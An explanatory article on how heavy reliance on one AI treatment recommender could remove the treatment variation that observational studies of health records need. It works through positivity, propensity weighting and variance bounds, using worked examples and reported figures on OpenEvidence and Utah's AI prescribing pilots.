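# Loss of treatment overlap in health records when one AI recommender dominates

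## What health records must contain before treatments can be compared

Electronic health records hold the diagnoses, treatments and outcomes of millions of patients, and researchers use them to compare two treatments when no randomized trial has settled which works better. The comparison requires that, among similar patients, some received one treatment and some the other. This usually happens without planning because doctors disagree. An AI recommender, a system that suggests or chooses a treatment for a patient, could end much of that disagreement if most clinicians consulted the same one and followed it. The records would keep growing, but the part useful for the comparison would shrink. A system retrained on them would learn a lot about the treatment it already tended to recommend but very little about the other.

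### Potential outcomes and confounding

Statisticians state the question in terms of potential outcomes. A patient who could receive treatment A or treatment B has two of them: Y(A), what would happen on A, and Y(B), what would happen on B. If the outcome is death within a year, each is either 1 or 0. The effect of choosing B over A for this patient is Y(B) − Y(A). Nobody ever observes it, since the patient takes one treatment and the other outcome never happens. A study can only hope for the average over a group, the average treatment effect:

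ATE = E[Y(B)] − E[Y(A)]

Here E is the average over all the patients in question. The ATE is an example of an estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* that choosing an estimand also settles which patients the answer concerns.

Comparing death rates between patients who got A and patients who got B is misleading when the two groups differ in ways that affect the outcome, a distortion known as confounding. Suppose 10,000 patients have the same disease, half mildly and half severely, and A and B work equally well. If doctors tend to reserve B for severe cases, patients who got B will probably die at a higher rate, and B will wrongly look like the worse treatment.

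| | Patients | Received B | Deaths on A | Deaths on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5,000 | 500 (10%) | 225 of 4,500 (5%) | 25 of 500 (5%) |
| Severe | 5,000 | 2,500 (50%) | 375 of 2,500 (15%) | 375 of 2,500 (15%) |
| All | 10,000 | 3,000 (30%) | 600 of 7,000 (8.6%) | 400 of 3,000 (13.3%) |

Judged by the bottom row, B looks dangerous. Within each severity group the two treatments are level. To recover the truth, an analyst takes the death rate on B in each group and averages the two rates according to the size of the groups: half of 5% plus half of 15% makes 10%. The same sum for A also gives 10%. Written generally, with T for the treatment a patient received and X for the recorded characteristics, the calculation is

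E[Y(B)] = Σ E[Y | T = B, X = x] × P(X = x)

where the sum runs over every kind of patient x. The left side is about what would happen if everyone took B. The right side contains only things that are in the records.

### The three conditions

Getting from the left side to the right takes three assumptions, and Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, show where each one enters.

Consistency means that if a patient took B, the outcome in their record is their Y(B). This requires B to be one definite treatment. Analysts usually also assume that one patient's treatment does not change another patient's outcome.

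No unmeasured confounding means that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the treatment they received is unrelated to their potential outcomes. In the table, severity is in the record, so the analyst can sort patients by it. If the hospital had not recorded severity, the analyst would have had only the bottom row. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) gives the example of statins, the cholesterol drugs. If wealth or education influences both who takes statins and who has a heart attack, and the record omits that factor, the estimate will be wrong and the analyst will be unable to detect the error from the data.

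The last condition is treatment overlap, which statisticians also call positivity. It is easiest to write with the propensity score, which Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, introduced as the probability of receiving a particular treatment given a patient's observed characteristics. Taking B as that treatment,

e(x) = P(T = B | X = x)

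and overlap is the requirement that

0 < e(x) < 1

for every kind of patient x in the population under study. If e(x) is 0 for some kind of patient, the formula above asks for the death rate on B in a group where no one took B, and there is no such number.

Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that adjusting for this single score is enough to remove the bias due to all the observed characteristics together, which is why so much of the later literature uses it. A common method weights each patient who received B by 1/e(x), and each patient who received A by 1/(1 − e(x)). In the table, a mild patient on B has a score of 0.1 and so counts as ten patients, while a severe patient on B counts as two. With these weights, deaths on B come to 250 plus 750, or 1,000 in 10,000, which is again 10%. The weight grows without limit as e(x) approaches zero, so a score barely above zero is not enough in practice. For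 this reason, Liu and colleagues use a stricter condition, requiring e(x) to stay at least some fixed distance from both 0 and 1.

When all three conditions hold, the ATE is identified, meaning that unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it. The data at hand may still not be enough to estimate it reliably.

Researchers who work with clinical records often don't mention these conditions. Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2023), in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, reviewed 79 studies that estimated the effects of treatments in intensive care. Fifty-four of them (68%) never mentioned positivity, and only seven mentioned all three conditions, though eleven studies checked positivity without naming it. Such omissions were more common in studies that used reinforcement learning, a family of methods that search past data for the best policy, or rule for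 assigning treatments to patients according to their characteristics. Those studies are the closest to building a recommender.

### Structural and practical violations

Overlap can fail because a group of patients can never receive one of the treatments, which is called a structural violation. Zivich and colleagues give the example of penicillin for patients with a known penicillin allergy. Hospitals make mistakes, so the probability of treatment is slightly above zero, but nobody would want to base a comparison on those mistakes. A rule can also create a structural violation, even when patients could physically take the drug. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* notes that under current stroke guidelines, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after the stroke generally do not qualify for clot-dissolving drugs. The records of hospitals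 that follow this rule therefore contain no comparison for late arrivals.

A practical violation, also called a "random" or "stochastic" violation, occurs when a group could have received the treatment but almost nobody in the data did. *A Practical Introduction to Bayesian Estimation of Causal Effects* (2020) gives the example of a sample that happens to contain no diabetic men on one of the treatments. Adding more patients may fill this kind of gap but will never fill a structural one, so Zivich and colleagues treat structural violations as a problem of identification and practical violations as a problem of estimation from a finite sample. Even so, almost every method in the simulations of *Toward a practical handbook for choosing among causal inference methods* (2026) performed poorly when overlap was low.

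Researchers disagree about whether overlap can be tested. Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2023), in *Causal thinking for decision making on EHR*, describe it as the only one of the conditions that can be tested with data. Liu and colleagues say it can't be tested directly, though an analyst can plot the estimated propensity scores of the two treatment groups and look for ranges where only one group appears. A small table in the paper by Zivich and colleagues supports the more cautious view. It divides a sample by two characteristics, and in one of the four resulting groups all 15 patients received the treatment. Such patients may be unable to go without it, or perhaps 1% of them do, in which case a sample of 15 would include no untreated patients about 86% of the time (0.99¹⁵). The data show the gap, but determining which explanation is right requires knowing how doctors make the decision.

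The conditions also conflict. Recording more about each patient makes unmeasured confounding less likely, but it divides the patients into smaller groups, and eventually some groups contain only one treatment. Doutreligne and colleagues warn about this in intensive care data, where a vital sign measured every hour can become dozens of separate characteristics.

### Where overlap has come from

Nobody assigns treatments at random in ordinary care, but health records still contain usable overlap, much of it because doctors differ in how they treat similar patients. *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes* (Currie, MacLeod and Musen, 2024) reviews a large body of research showing that these differences are often so large that each doctor can be said to have a practice style. It cites Berndt and colleagues (2015), who found that a typical doctor writes two thirds of their antipsychotic prescriptions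 for the same drug, and that the favourite drug varies from doctor to doctor. It also cites Badinski and colleagues (2023), who attribute roughly a third of the regional differences in older Americans' use of health care to how intensively the local doctors treat. Treatment also varies between hospitals. In the heart attack registry used in *Intra-Aortic Balloon Pump Counterpulsation during Primary Percutaneous Coronary Intervention*, low-use centres gave a mechanical heart pump to 12.8% of patients and high-use centres gave it to 42.5%.

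Training, beliefs and money all contribute to differences in how doctors treat similar patients. In Currie and colleagues' model, a doctor sees a noisy signal of what the patient needs and chooses the more intensive treatment when the signal passes a personal threshold. A highly skilled diagnostician reads the signal well and fits the treatment to the patient. A less skilled one chooses whatever seems right for the average patient, which makes care more uniform within that practice but can make it more varied between practices when doctors hold different beliefs. If the model is right, some of the overlap in medical records is a by-product of imperfect judgement. This variation helps researchers but has meant worse care for some patients, so a tool that removed it could do good.

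Variation in treatment helps a comparison only if, given what the record contains, it is unrelated to patients' prognosis, and much variation fails this test. Walker, Sanderson and colleagues (2024), in *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies*, describe the COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers developed to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. Doctors therefore gave them to patients already at higher risk of stomach trouble. In the records, patients on the gentler drugs had more complications, and adjusting for measured differences between patients did not fully remove the gap. The records included plenty of patients on each type of drug, but the comparison was still biased because doctors had chosen the drug according to the patient's risk.

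A doctor's habits are more promising, because they usually form before the next patient arrives. Researchers often measure these habits by what the doctor prescribed to earlier patients and use them as an instrumental variable, which is something that influences which treatment a patient gets, affects the outcome only through that treatment, and shares no uncontrolled cause with the outcome. For antidepressants in Britain, *Physicians' prescribing preferences were a potential instrument for patients' actual prescriptions* found that doctors' earlier prescriptions predicted their later ones and had weaker links to potential confounders than the patients' actual prescriptions did. The method's weakness, which Walker and colleagues acknowledge, is that a doctor who favours a certain drug may also differ in the other care they provide.

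Variation in treatment can mislead when it depends on differences in patients' health that the records miss, and the error can be large. Stukel, Fisher and colleagues (2007), in *Analysis of Observational Studies in the Presence of Treatment Selection Bias*, followed 122,124 older Americans hospitalized with a heart attack to see whether cardiac catheterization, the first step of invasive treatment, lowered mortality. Overlap seemed good. When they sorted patients into tenths by propensity score, about 18% of the lowest tenth had undergone the procedure and about 10% of the highest tenth had not. Yet after adjustment for 65 characteristics by three standard methods, catheterization appeared to cut mortality by about half, whereas randomized trials of invasive care had found benefits of 8% to 21%. Doctors had apparently chosen healthier patients in ways the charts did not capture, and patients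 also had to survive long enough to have the procedure.

The team then compared patients by region. Catheterization rates ranged from 29% in some regions to 82% in others, while the patients were much alike, with predicted one-year mortality of 26.1% in the fifth of patients living where rates were lowest and 24.6% in the fifth living where they were highest. This comparison gave a 16% reduction, within the range of the trials. The estimate is limited because it applies only to patients whose treatment depended on where they lived, and because regions with high rates also had more large, specialized hospitals. Still, it came much closer to the trials than the standard methods did, and Stukel and colleagues could obtain it only because catheterization rates varied by region.

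### The comparison in numbers

This example keeps the totals from the earlier table but removes the difference in severity. Before any recommender is introduced, 10,000 patients a year, alike in everything that affects their survival, receive either A or B. Thirty percent get B because they happen to see a doctor who prefers it, so the propensity score is 0.3 for every patient and overlap holds comfortably. About 10% of patients on each treatment die within a year, 700 of the 7,000 on A and 300 of the 3,000 on B.

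With patients this similar, the analyst can simply subtract one death rate from the other. The difference is zero, and its standard error is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 7,000 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 3,000) ≈ 0.0065

or about 0.65 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1.3 to +1.3 points, so a single year of records is enough to rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that B saves or costs more than about 13 lives per 1,000 patients. Had B really cut mortality from 10% to 8%, one year's data would have shown a statistically significant difference about nine times in ten. Pooling five such years would narrow the interval to about 0.6 points either way.

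The 3,000 patients on B account for 70% of the variance (the square of the standard error), and that group would shrink if a recommender favoured A.

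## How one recommender comes to decide most treatments

How much the group on B shrinks depends on how often clinicians consult the recommender and how often they follow it. Coverage, c, is the share of relevant treatment decisions in which a clinician consults the recommender. Deference, d, is the probability that a clinician who consults it adopts its suggestion, whatever they would have chosen alone. Suppose the recommender suggests A for every patient in the running example, and clinicians decide as they did before whenever they don't consult it or don't defer to it.

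A patient can then reach B by two routes. With probability 1 − c the clinician never consults the system, and the patient gets B with the old probability p. With probability c(1 − d) the clinician consults it but makes up their own mind, and again the patient gets B with probability p. Deferring always leads to A, so

share on B = (1 − c)p + c(1 − d)p = (1 − cd) × p

In the running example p is 0.3.

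| Coverage | Deference | Share still on B | Patients on B per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 30% | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.5% | 2,250 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 16.5% | 1,650 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 4.35% | 435 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.3% | 30 |

Because the formula multiplies coverage by deference, B becomes rare only when both are high. If clinicians consulted the system in half of their decisions and always followed it, 15% of patients would still get B. When both are near 1, small increases greatly reduce the number of patients on B. With full coverage, for example, raising deference from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts that number from 150 to 30.

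The formula does not require A to be the better treatment. When some doctors slightly prefer A and others slightly prefer B, their choices roughly offset each other in the records. But a single system that slightly favors A can recommend it to every patient, and it may favor A only because that drug appears more often in its training data.

The number of patients who stay on B depends mainly on how doctors who would have chosen B use the system, since the other 70% of patients would have received A anyway. Averages across all doctors can hide this group's behaviour. Suppose doctors who favour A always consult the system and follow it, while doctors who favour B consult it in 60% of decisions and defer in 70% of those. Averaged over all decisions, coverage is 0.88 and deference about 0.94, almost the same as in the fourth row of the table, and the formula gives about 520 patients remaining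 on B. The actual number is 1,740, because only the doctors who favour B ever skip the system or reject its advice.

### Agreement is not deference

A hospital can count how often the prescription matched the recommendation, and vendors like to publish such figures. But a clinician who intended to prescribe A all along will match a recommendation of A without deferring to anything. Among patients whose clinician consulted the system,

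agreement = d + (1 − d)(1 − p)

With no deference at all, agreement in the running example would be 70%. With deference of 0.95 it would be 98.5%. Rearranging the formula gives

d = (agreement − (1 − p)) / p

so an observed agreement of 95% corresponds to deference of only 0.83. At coverage of 0.9 that would leave 750 patients on B, where someone who mistook agreement for deference would expect 435. The correction works only if the analyst knows p, which has to come from records made before the system arrived, and only if clinicians' own preferences have not moved since.

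Doctronic, an American company whose AI system renews prescriptions in Utah, told regulators that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. If the physicians made those plans without seeing the system's, they agreed with it almost completely without deferring to it at all. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that, during the pilot's first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended. Any doctor would presumably have renewed many of those prescriptions, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the system changed a physician's mind.

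Measuring deference properly takes a different design. Researchers can ask clinicians to write down a choice before they see the advice, then count how many of those whose choice differed from the advice switch to it. Or they can show the advice for a random half of patients and compare the treatments the two halves receive.

### How concentrated AI use has become

Use is easier to measure, and the best figures concern OpenEvidence, a platform that uses language models to answer clinicians' questions and cites published research and guidelines. Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues analysed its American usage logs in a study that *JAMA* published in October 2026. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* gives the totals as 271 million queries from 952,008 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants between January 2024 and June 2026.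 Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265, and their average number of queries rose from 18 a month to 39.5. By 2026, about 90% of the clinicians who used the platform in one month used it again the next. Three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data but did not fund the research.

Those figures imply about 28 million queries in June 2026. Use has probably grown since. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the platform received more than 42 million queries in October and that nearly two in three American physicians rely on it.

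OpenEvidence seems to be well ahead of its competitors. In the NOHARM study, run by a research network of Stanford and Harvard physicians, one group of doctors could use any tool they liked while working through clinical cases. They used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of their responses and all other external AI chatbots combined in 19.8%, according to a press release from OpenEvidence (2026). The company is not a neutral source, since it chose which result to advertise. Yet even in a study about AI, with every tool allowed, doctors used the leading one in fewer than a quarter of responses. With coverage of 0.223, 23.3% of the patients in the running example would still be on B, even if the doctors followed every suggestion.

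The *JAMA* figures suggest that coverage is even lower in ordinary practice. About a third of physicians' queries (33.1%) concerned treatment and management, compared with 13.9% for diagnosis. Arab 48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026) adds that these shares come from a classified sample of 38.8 million queries, and that active physicians averaged 37.1 queries a month. That makes about 12 treatment queries per physician per month. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 20 days has 400 visits, so the platform would be consulted about treatment in roughly 3% of them. This estimate is crude, since some visits involve no treatment decision and others involve several, but it is far below 0.9.

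However, coverage of particular decisions can be much higher than the average over all of medicine. Doctors don't look up what they do every day. According to Arab 48, the share of queries outside the physician's own specialty ranged from 35% among oncologists and haematologists to 88% among emergency physicians. Doctors have weaker preferences about unfamiliar decisions and are probably readier to take advice on them. Coverage and deference may therefore both be highest for the decisions that doctors find uncertain. Those are also the decisions on which doctors have tended to disagree, and so the ones for which health records have been most useful.

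Less experienced clinicians also use the system more. TechTarget reported that clinicians with less than ten years in practice sent 43.4 queries a month per active user, compared with 29.9 among those with twenty years or more. The formula assumes that clinicians decide as they did before whenever they don't consult the system. This is plausible for a surgeon with settled habits, but less so for residents, who are still forming theirs. If residents learn from the system to prescribe A, they will do so even without consulting it, and the share on B will fall below what the formula predicts.

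### Consulting and following

Doctors often ask about treatment without asking which one to choose. Treatment questions in the *JAMA* study included how to adjust a dose, whether a drug was safe and how to handle complications. A doctor who has already chosen B and asks for the right dose will usually get an answer about B. Such a query counts as use of the platform but doesn't move the patient to A.

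The little research on OpenEvidence's influence suggests that this is common. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations, found that the platform often reinforced clinical decisions instead of changing them. The review could include only 11 studies, many of them narrow, so it can't establish how much doctors defer to the platform. If the pattern holds, though, doctors could use the platform heavily and still vary in how they treat patients, because each would find support for what they already meant to do.

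Older decision support software has been studied for longer, and its effects were modest. It typically shows a reminder or warning while the doctor is writing an order. Kwan and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 controlled trials and found that the software raised the share of patients receiving the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points on average. In the running example, this would raise A from 70% to 75.8% and leave 24.2% of patients on B, so the product of coverage and deference would be only 0.19.

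A reminder on a screen is a much weaker influence than a system that can discuss the patient and answer objections, so the trials may be a poor guide to how doctors will respond to such systems. They do show that doctors will not necessarily follow a recommender just because every clinic has one.

Clinicians also respond differently to the same AI assistance. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without AI. The effect of AI on accuracy varied widely among them, and years of experience did not reliably predict it. The task was diagnosis, but if doctors vary as much in how they respond to treatment advice, the more independent ones will keep prescribing B after their colleagues have stopped, so the records will still include patients on B.

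### Less room for the clinician

Utah is testing arrangements that leave the clinician much less to decide. Since January 2026, its residents have been able to renew prescriptions through Doctronic, under an agreement in which the state relaxes certain rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the process. The patient picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers some questions and pays $4. Under the pilot's design, physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system handles requests alone and calls in a clinician only when its own rules require it.

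Utah's pilot is moving slowly. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal the system recommended. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made from January to September, according to Nonalgorithmic. In 13 of the renewals reviewed by physicians, both reviewers disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reported that the state's medical licensing board asked in April for the program to be suspended immediately, and the state refused. The state later dropped two drugs from the list.

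Doctronic's automated renewals pose a limited threat to overlap because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from issuing new prescriptions or changing a treatment plan. A patient whose doctor started them on B therefore stays on B, and the records still reflect differences between the original prescribers. But automated renewals may eliminate the appointment at which a doctor would have changed the drug. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the licensing board, has said that when he sees patients after six months, their history or situation has often changed. If fewer patients switch drugs, the records will contain fewer who can be compared with similar patients who did not switch.

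A newer pilot in the same state comes closer to the situation in the formula because software chooses the treatment. The company Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions this way in October 2026. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), patients scan their face with a phone and enter their medical history, and the software scores the acne, picks one of eight creams or gels and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. A physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards, once a week. Later, a physician will review a sample of at least 10% each month.

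After the first 100 patients, no clinician reviews the recommendation before it becomes a prescription, so coverage and deference are both 1 for people who use the app. If the software always gives the same product to people with the same scan and history, its records will contain no overlap, however many patients it treats. The stakes are low here, since most people with acne do not use the app and the products carry little risk. If a company with most of the market used the same design for a serious disease, the result would match the last row of the table or be more extreme.

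### Which option would become rare

So far A and B have both been drugs, but often one option is to do nothing. A 2026 cost study in *NEJM AI* found that AI models often added tests where physicians had ordered none. If that tendency carried over into practice, untested patients would become scarce.

Suppose doctors used to leave out a test for 30% of similar patients. At coverage of 0.9 and deference of 0.95, a system that always suggested the test would reduce the untested group to 4.35%. Extra tests cost money and can lead to further procedures, so losing the ability to check their value would matter even if each suggestion looked reasonable. Doctors may be more likely to ignore a suggested test than a suggested drug, which would keep the untested group larger.

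### When recommendations differ

All the calculations above assume that the system recommends A every time. If it recommends B in a fraction r of consultations, regardless of what kind of patient it is, the share becomes

share on B = (1 − cd)p + cd × r

and r does not have to be large to make a difference. With coverage of 0.9 and deference of 0.95 as before, recommending B one time in twenty raises the share on B from 4.35% to 8.6%.

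Two doctors with similar patients can receive different advice from the same language model product, because these models normally generate text with some randomness and their answers depend on how the question is worded. Updates can also change the advice. According to the review of early OpenEvidence studies, the company updates the platform continuously, which makes evaluations from different dates hard to compare. An update could move a whole category of patients from A to B within a week.

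Different models can also disagree, as a 2026 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* by researchers at Ben-Gurion University and the Israeli health organisation Clalit reported. Suppose a rival that favours B handled a fifth of consultations in the running example. About 21% of patients would then be on B, not far below the original 30%, and an analyst might use the difference between vendors to estimate the treatments' effects. Such disagreement protects overlap only while several products have a real share of the market. If one product answers 99% of the questions, the others can affect few patients' treatment.

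Geography can preserve variation in the same way. According to Avvenire, OpenEvidence withdrew from the European Union and the United Kingdom in 2026, citing the EU's AI Act, so doctors there will not all change their treatment choices along with American doctors. European patients and the other care they receive also differ from those in America, which limits how far European records could replace American ones.

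### Has AI narrowed practice variation?

None of these figures directly measures whether similar patients now receive more similar treatment. The *JAMA* study counted users and classified their questions. In Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, Jena says little is known about how many doctors use AI, what they use it for and how it affects patients. The study addresses the first two. Utah's AI office had put off most outcome measures until later phases of the Doctronic pilot.

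A direct test would take one decision, such as the choice between two drugs for the same condition, and compare prescribing before and after a recommender is adopted. It would measure the share of similar patients who receive each drug and how much that share varies between doctors. If the recommender were making practice uniform, the variation would shrink and one drug's share would move towards zero.

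The analyst would have to do this within groups of similar patients, because totals can hide a loss of overlap. Suppose a system recommended B to the oldest 3,000 of 10,000 patients and A to everyone else, and every doctor complied. The records would still show 30% of patients on B, but no age group would contain patients on both treatments.

It is harder to find a fair baseline for measuring how AI recommenders change prescribing, because doctors choose whether to use them, and early adopters are younger and may have been changing their prescribing anyway. Comparing periods before and after an official launch may not help either. At NYU Langone, a large New York health system, clinicians were already using OpenEvidence on their own before it was formally integrated, so the months before the launch already include some use of the tool.

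## What happens to effect estimates as the alternative becomes rare

As a recommender moves patients from B to A, any estimate of the difference between the treatments becomes noisier, because it relies on fewer patients on B to represent everyone else. The estimate can also become more biased if the few patients who still get B differ from the rest in ways the record doesn't show. The added noise can be calculated, but the bias depends on why doctors still choose B.

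### Weighting the patients who remain

Inverse-probability weighting is the method that let one mild patient on B count as ten in the severity table. In real records the analyst first has to fit a model that estimates the propensity score, e(x), for every patient. The next step is to add up the weighted outcomes of the patients on B and divide by n, the number of patients in the whole study, including those on A:

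estimated E[Y(B)] = (1/n) × Σ Yᵢ / e(xᵢ)

Subtracting the matching figure for A gives the estimated average treatment effect.

The method works because a fraction e(x) of the patients of kind x received B, and each of them counts 1/e(x) times. The product is 1, so the patients on B represent everyone of their kind. This holds however small e(x) is, provided it isn't zero. Even when B is rare, the estimate is therefore right on average over many repetitions of the study, but a single study can be far off.

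Suppose that, for the patients in the severity table, a recommender that always suggests A reaches full coverage and a deference of 0.99. The scores fall from 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.001 and 0.005, leaving about 5 mild and 25 severe patients on B, with weights of 1,000 and 200. Each death among the 5 mild patients now adds ten percentage points to the estimated mortality on B, up from a tenth of a point. Mild patients seldom die, so in about 78% of years none of the 5 dies, and the estimate for B averages 7.5%. In the other years it averages more than 17%. The long-run average is still the correct 10%, but an analyst with one year of records will usually underestimate mortality on B and occasionally overestimate it greatly.

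Analysts often respond by capping the largest weights. Spreafico (2025) tested this in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, using simulated patients with HIV. Patients with low counts of CD4 immune cells nearly always started treatment, so few patients with low counts went untreated. In one scenario, with 1,000 datasets of 500 patients each, the coefficient most directly tied to the treatment effect had a true value of −1.5.

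| Capping of weights | Average estimate (truth: −1.5) | Spread between datasets (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.82 | 0.92 |
| At the 1st and 99th percentiles | −1.24 | 0.58 |
| At the 5th and 95th percentiles | −0.27 | 0.47 |

Mildly capping the weights made the estimates steadier but added modest bias. Heavier capping made them steadier still, but most of the effect disappeared, because the patients with the largest weights were the rare ones who provided the information needed to estimate it. In the most severe scenarios, patients who were never treated appeared to survive longer than patients who were always treated, the reverse of the truth. Larger samples reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

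### A limit on every method

Weighting is only one way to use the records, and another method might waste less information. However, there is a floor below which the variance cannot go, at least in large samples and without further assumptions about how outcomes depend on patients' characteristics. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, discuss this bound, which in the notation used here is

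variance ≥ (1/n) × E[ Var(Y(B) | X) / e(X) + Var(Y(A) | X) / (1 − e(X)) + (τ(X) − ATE)² ]

Here τ(X) is the average effect among patients with characteristics X, so the last term measures how much the effect varies across kinds of patients. The other two terms contain 1/e(X) and 1/(1 − e(X)), and one of these fractions becomes very large as the score e(X) approaches 0 or 1.

In the running example all patients are alike, so the last term is zero and both variances are 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With e = 0.3 and 10,000 patients, the bound gives a standard error of 0.65 percentage points. Simple subtraction gave the same figure earlier, so no other method could have done better. The table repeats the calculation for smaller shares on B, most of which come from the coverage and deference formula.

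| Share on B | Patients on B | 1/e | 1/(1 − e) | 95% interval, percentage points | Patients needed for the original precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 3.3 | 1.43 | ±1.3 | 10,000 |
| 15% | 1,500 | 6.7 | 1.18 | ±1.6 | 16,500 |
| 4.35% | 435 | 23 | 1.05 | ±2.9 | 50,500 |
| 0.3% | 30 | 333 | 1.003 | ±10.8 | 702,000 |

Losing the first half of the patients on B widens the interval by only 28%. Further losses widen it quickly, and the growing number of patients on A barely offsets this because 1/(1 − e) cannot fall below 1. With 0.3% of patients on B, regaining the original precision would take 70 years of records, and both treatments would probably be obsolete by then.

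The chance of detecting a real difference falls too. If B cut mortality from 10% to 8%, the chance of detecting it in one year of records would be about 90% with 3,000 patients on B, about a third with 435, and 7% with 30. A test of two identical treatments gives a false alarm 5% of the time, so a test with 30 patients is close to useless. With 30 patients and 3 deaths, the interval of ±10.8 percentage points is also only an approximation. An exact calculation gives a range of 2% to 27% for mortality on B. Thirty patients would be enough to detect a treatment that killed half of them, but not to choose between two reasonable drugs.

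Extra records help only when they include patients who could have received either treatment. *Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* compared natalizumab and fingolimod, two multiple sclerosis drugs. In one test, the researchers added patients who had started natalizumab before fingolimod was available, which brought the total to 7,118. This made the results depend more on the choice of method. With weighting, the estimated difference in relapses barely changed, but the estimated difference in worsening disability shrank substantially, though the confidence intervals overlapped. With matching, the estimated difference in relapses became much larger.

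### Effective sample size

A simple count of patients on B overstates how much they can tell an analyst when their weights are unequal. The effective sample size corrects for this. It is the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If all the weights are equal, this is just the number of patients, so in the running example the 435 patients on B count as 435. In the severity table they would not. The original 3,000 patients on B had weights of 10 and 2, which gives

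n_eff = (500 × 10 + 2,500 × 2)² / (500 × 10² + 2,500 × 2²) ≈ 1,667

After the recommender reduced them to 30, with weights of 1,000 and 200, their effective sample size would be about 17.

Analysts can also compute the effective sample size separately for each set of weights, to see which set causes the most loss. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) did this for patients followed over several years. One set of weights corrected for who started which treatment, and another corrected for removing patients from the analysis once they departed from the treatment strategy under study. In the full cohort, departures from the strategy caused most of the loss. In a cohort restricted to improve overlap, the initial choice of treatment became the main problem, and the effective sample size was still only 25% to 35% of the original number of patients.

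### Who still gets the alternative

So far the patients still on B have been a random subset of the original group. But in practice, a doctor who overrides a recommender usually has a reason, which may never be recorded. Stürmer (2019), in *Lesson14 Patients treated contrary to prediction*, suggests two such reasons. A doctor may withhold the usual treatment because a patient is frail, or give an unusual one as a last resort because the prognosis is hopeless. Stürmer points to high mortality among rheumatoid arthritis patients whose treatment was the opposite of what their records predicted. If these explanations are right, unmeasured confounding will be worst at the extremes of the propensity score, where one treatment is rare. Stürmer, Webster-Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Propensity Score Weighting and Trimming Strategies for Reducing Variance and Bias*, simulated both kinds of decision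 by adding two risk factors hidden from the analyst.

A few such patients can greatly distort the estimate for B once B is rare. Suppose that each year doctors give B to 20 patients as a last resort, that half of them die whichever treatment they get, and that nothing in the record sets them apart. Everyone else has the usual 10% mortality, and the treatments are equally good. With 3,000 patients on B, those 20 raise its apparent mortality by 0.3 percentage points, too little to notice. If only 435 patients get B, including the same 20, the error is 1.8 points. If only 30 do, 11 of them die, and B appears to have a mortality of 37%.

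The error is proportional to 1/(number on B), while the width of the confidence interval is roughly proportional to 1/√(number on B). As B becomes rare, the error grows faster than the interval. In this example, the error exceeds the margin of error at about 185 patients. Collecting 702,000 records would make the problem worse in one respect, because the interval would be narrow but centered on the wrong estimate.

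This outcome isn't inevitable. If the remaining patients get B because their doctors never use the recommender, they may be as ordinary as the 3,000 were, and then the estimate only loses precision. The error can also run in the other direction, for instance if doctors override the system only for patients who seem strong enough to tolerate B. The error depends on whether the recommender removes the patients who got B out of habit and leaves those who got it for a reason. A good recommender might well do this, since doctors would accept its advice in routine cases and override it in unusual ones.

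### Was the old variation worth keeping?

A sceptic could argue that a recommender destroys little of value because treatment choices were confounded long before AI. A simulation by Brooks and Ohsfeldt (2013), in which treatment depended on both measured and unmeasured factors, supports this view. Propensity score methods work only if something unrelated to the measured factors also influences treatment, since otherwise similar patients would all be treated alike. In the simulation, these methods made the two treatment groups more unequal in that unmeasured influence than they had been in the unweighted sample. This is harmless if the influence was a doctor's habit, but adjustment can make the comparison worse if it was a sign that the patient was dying.

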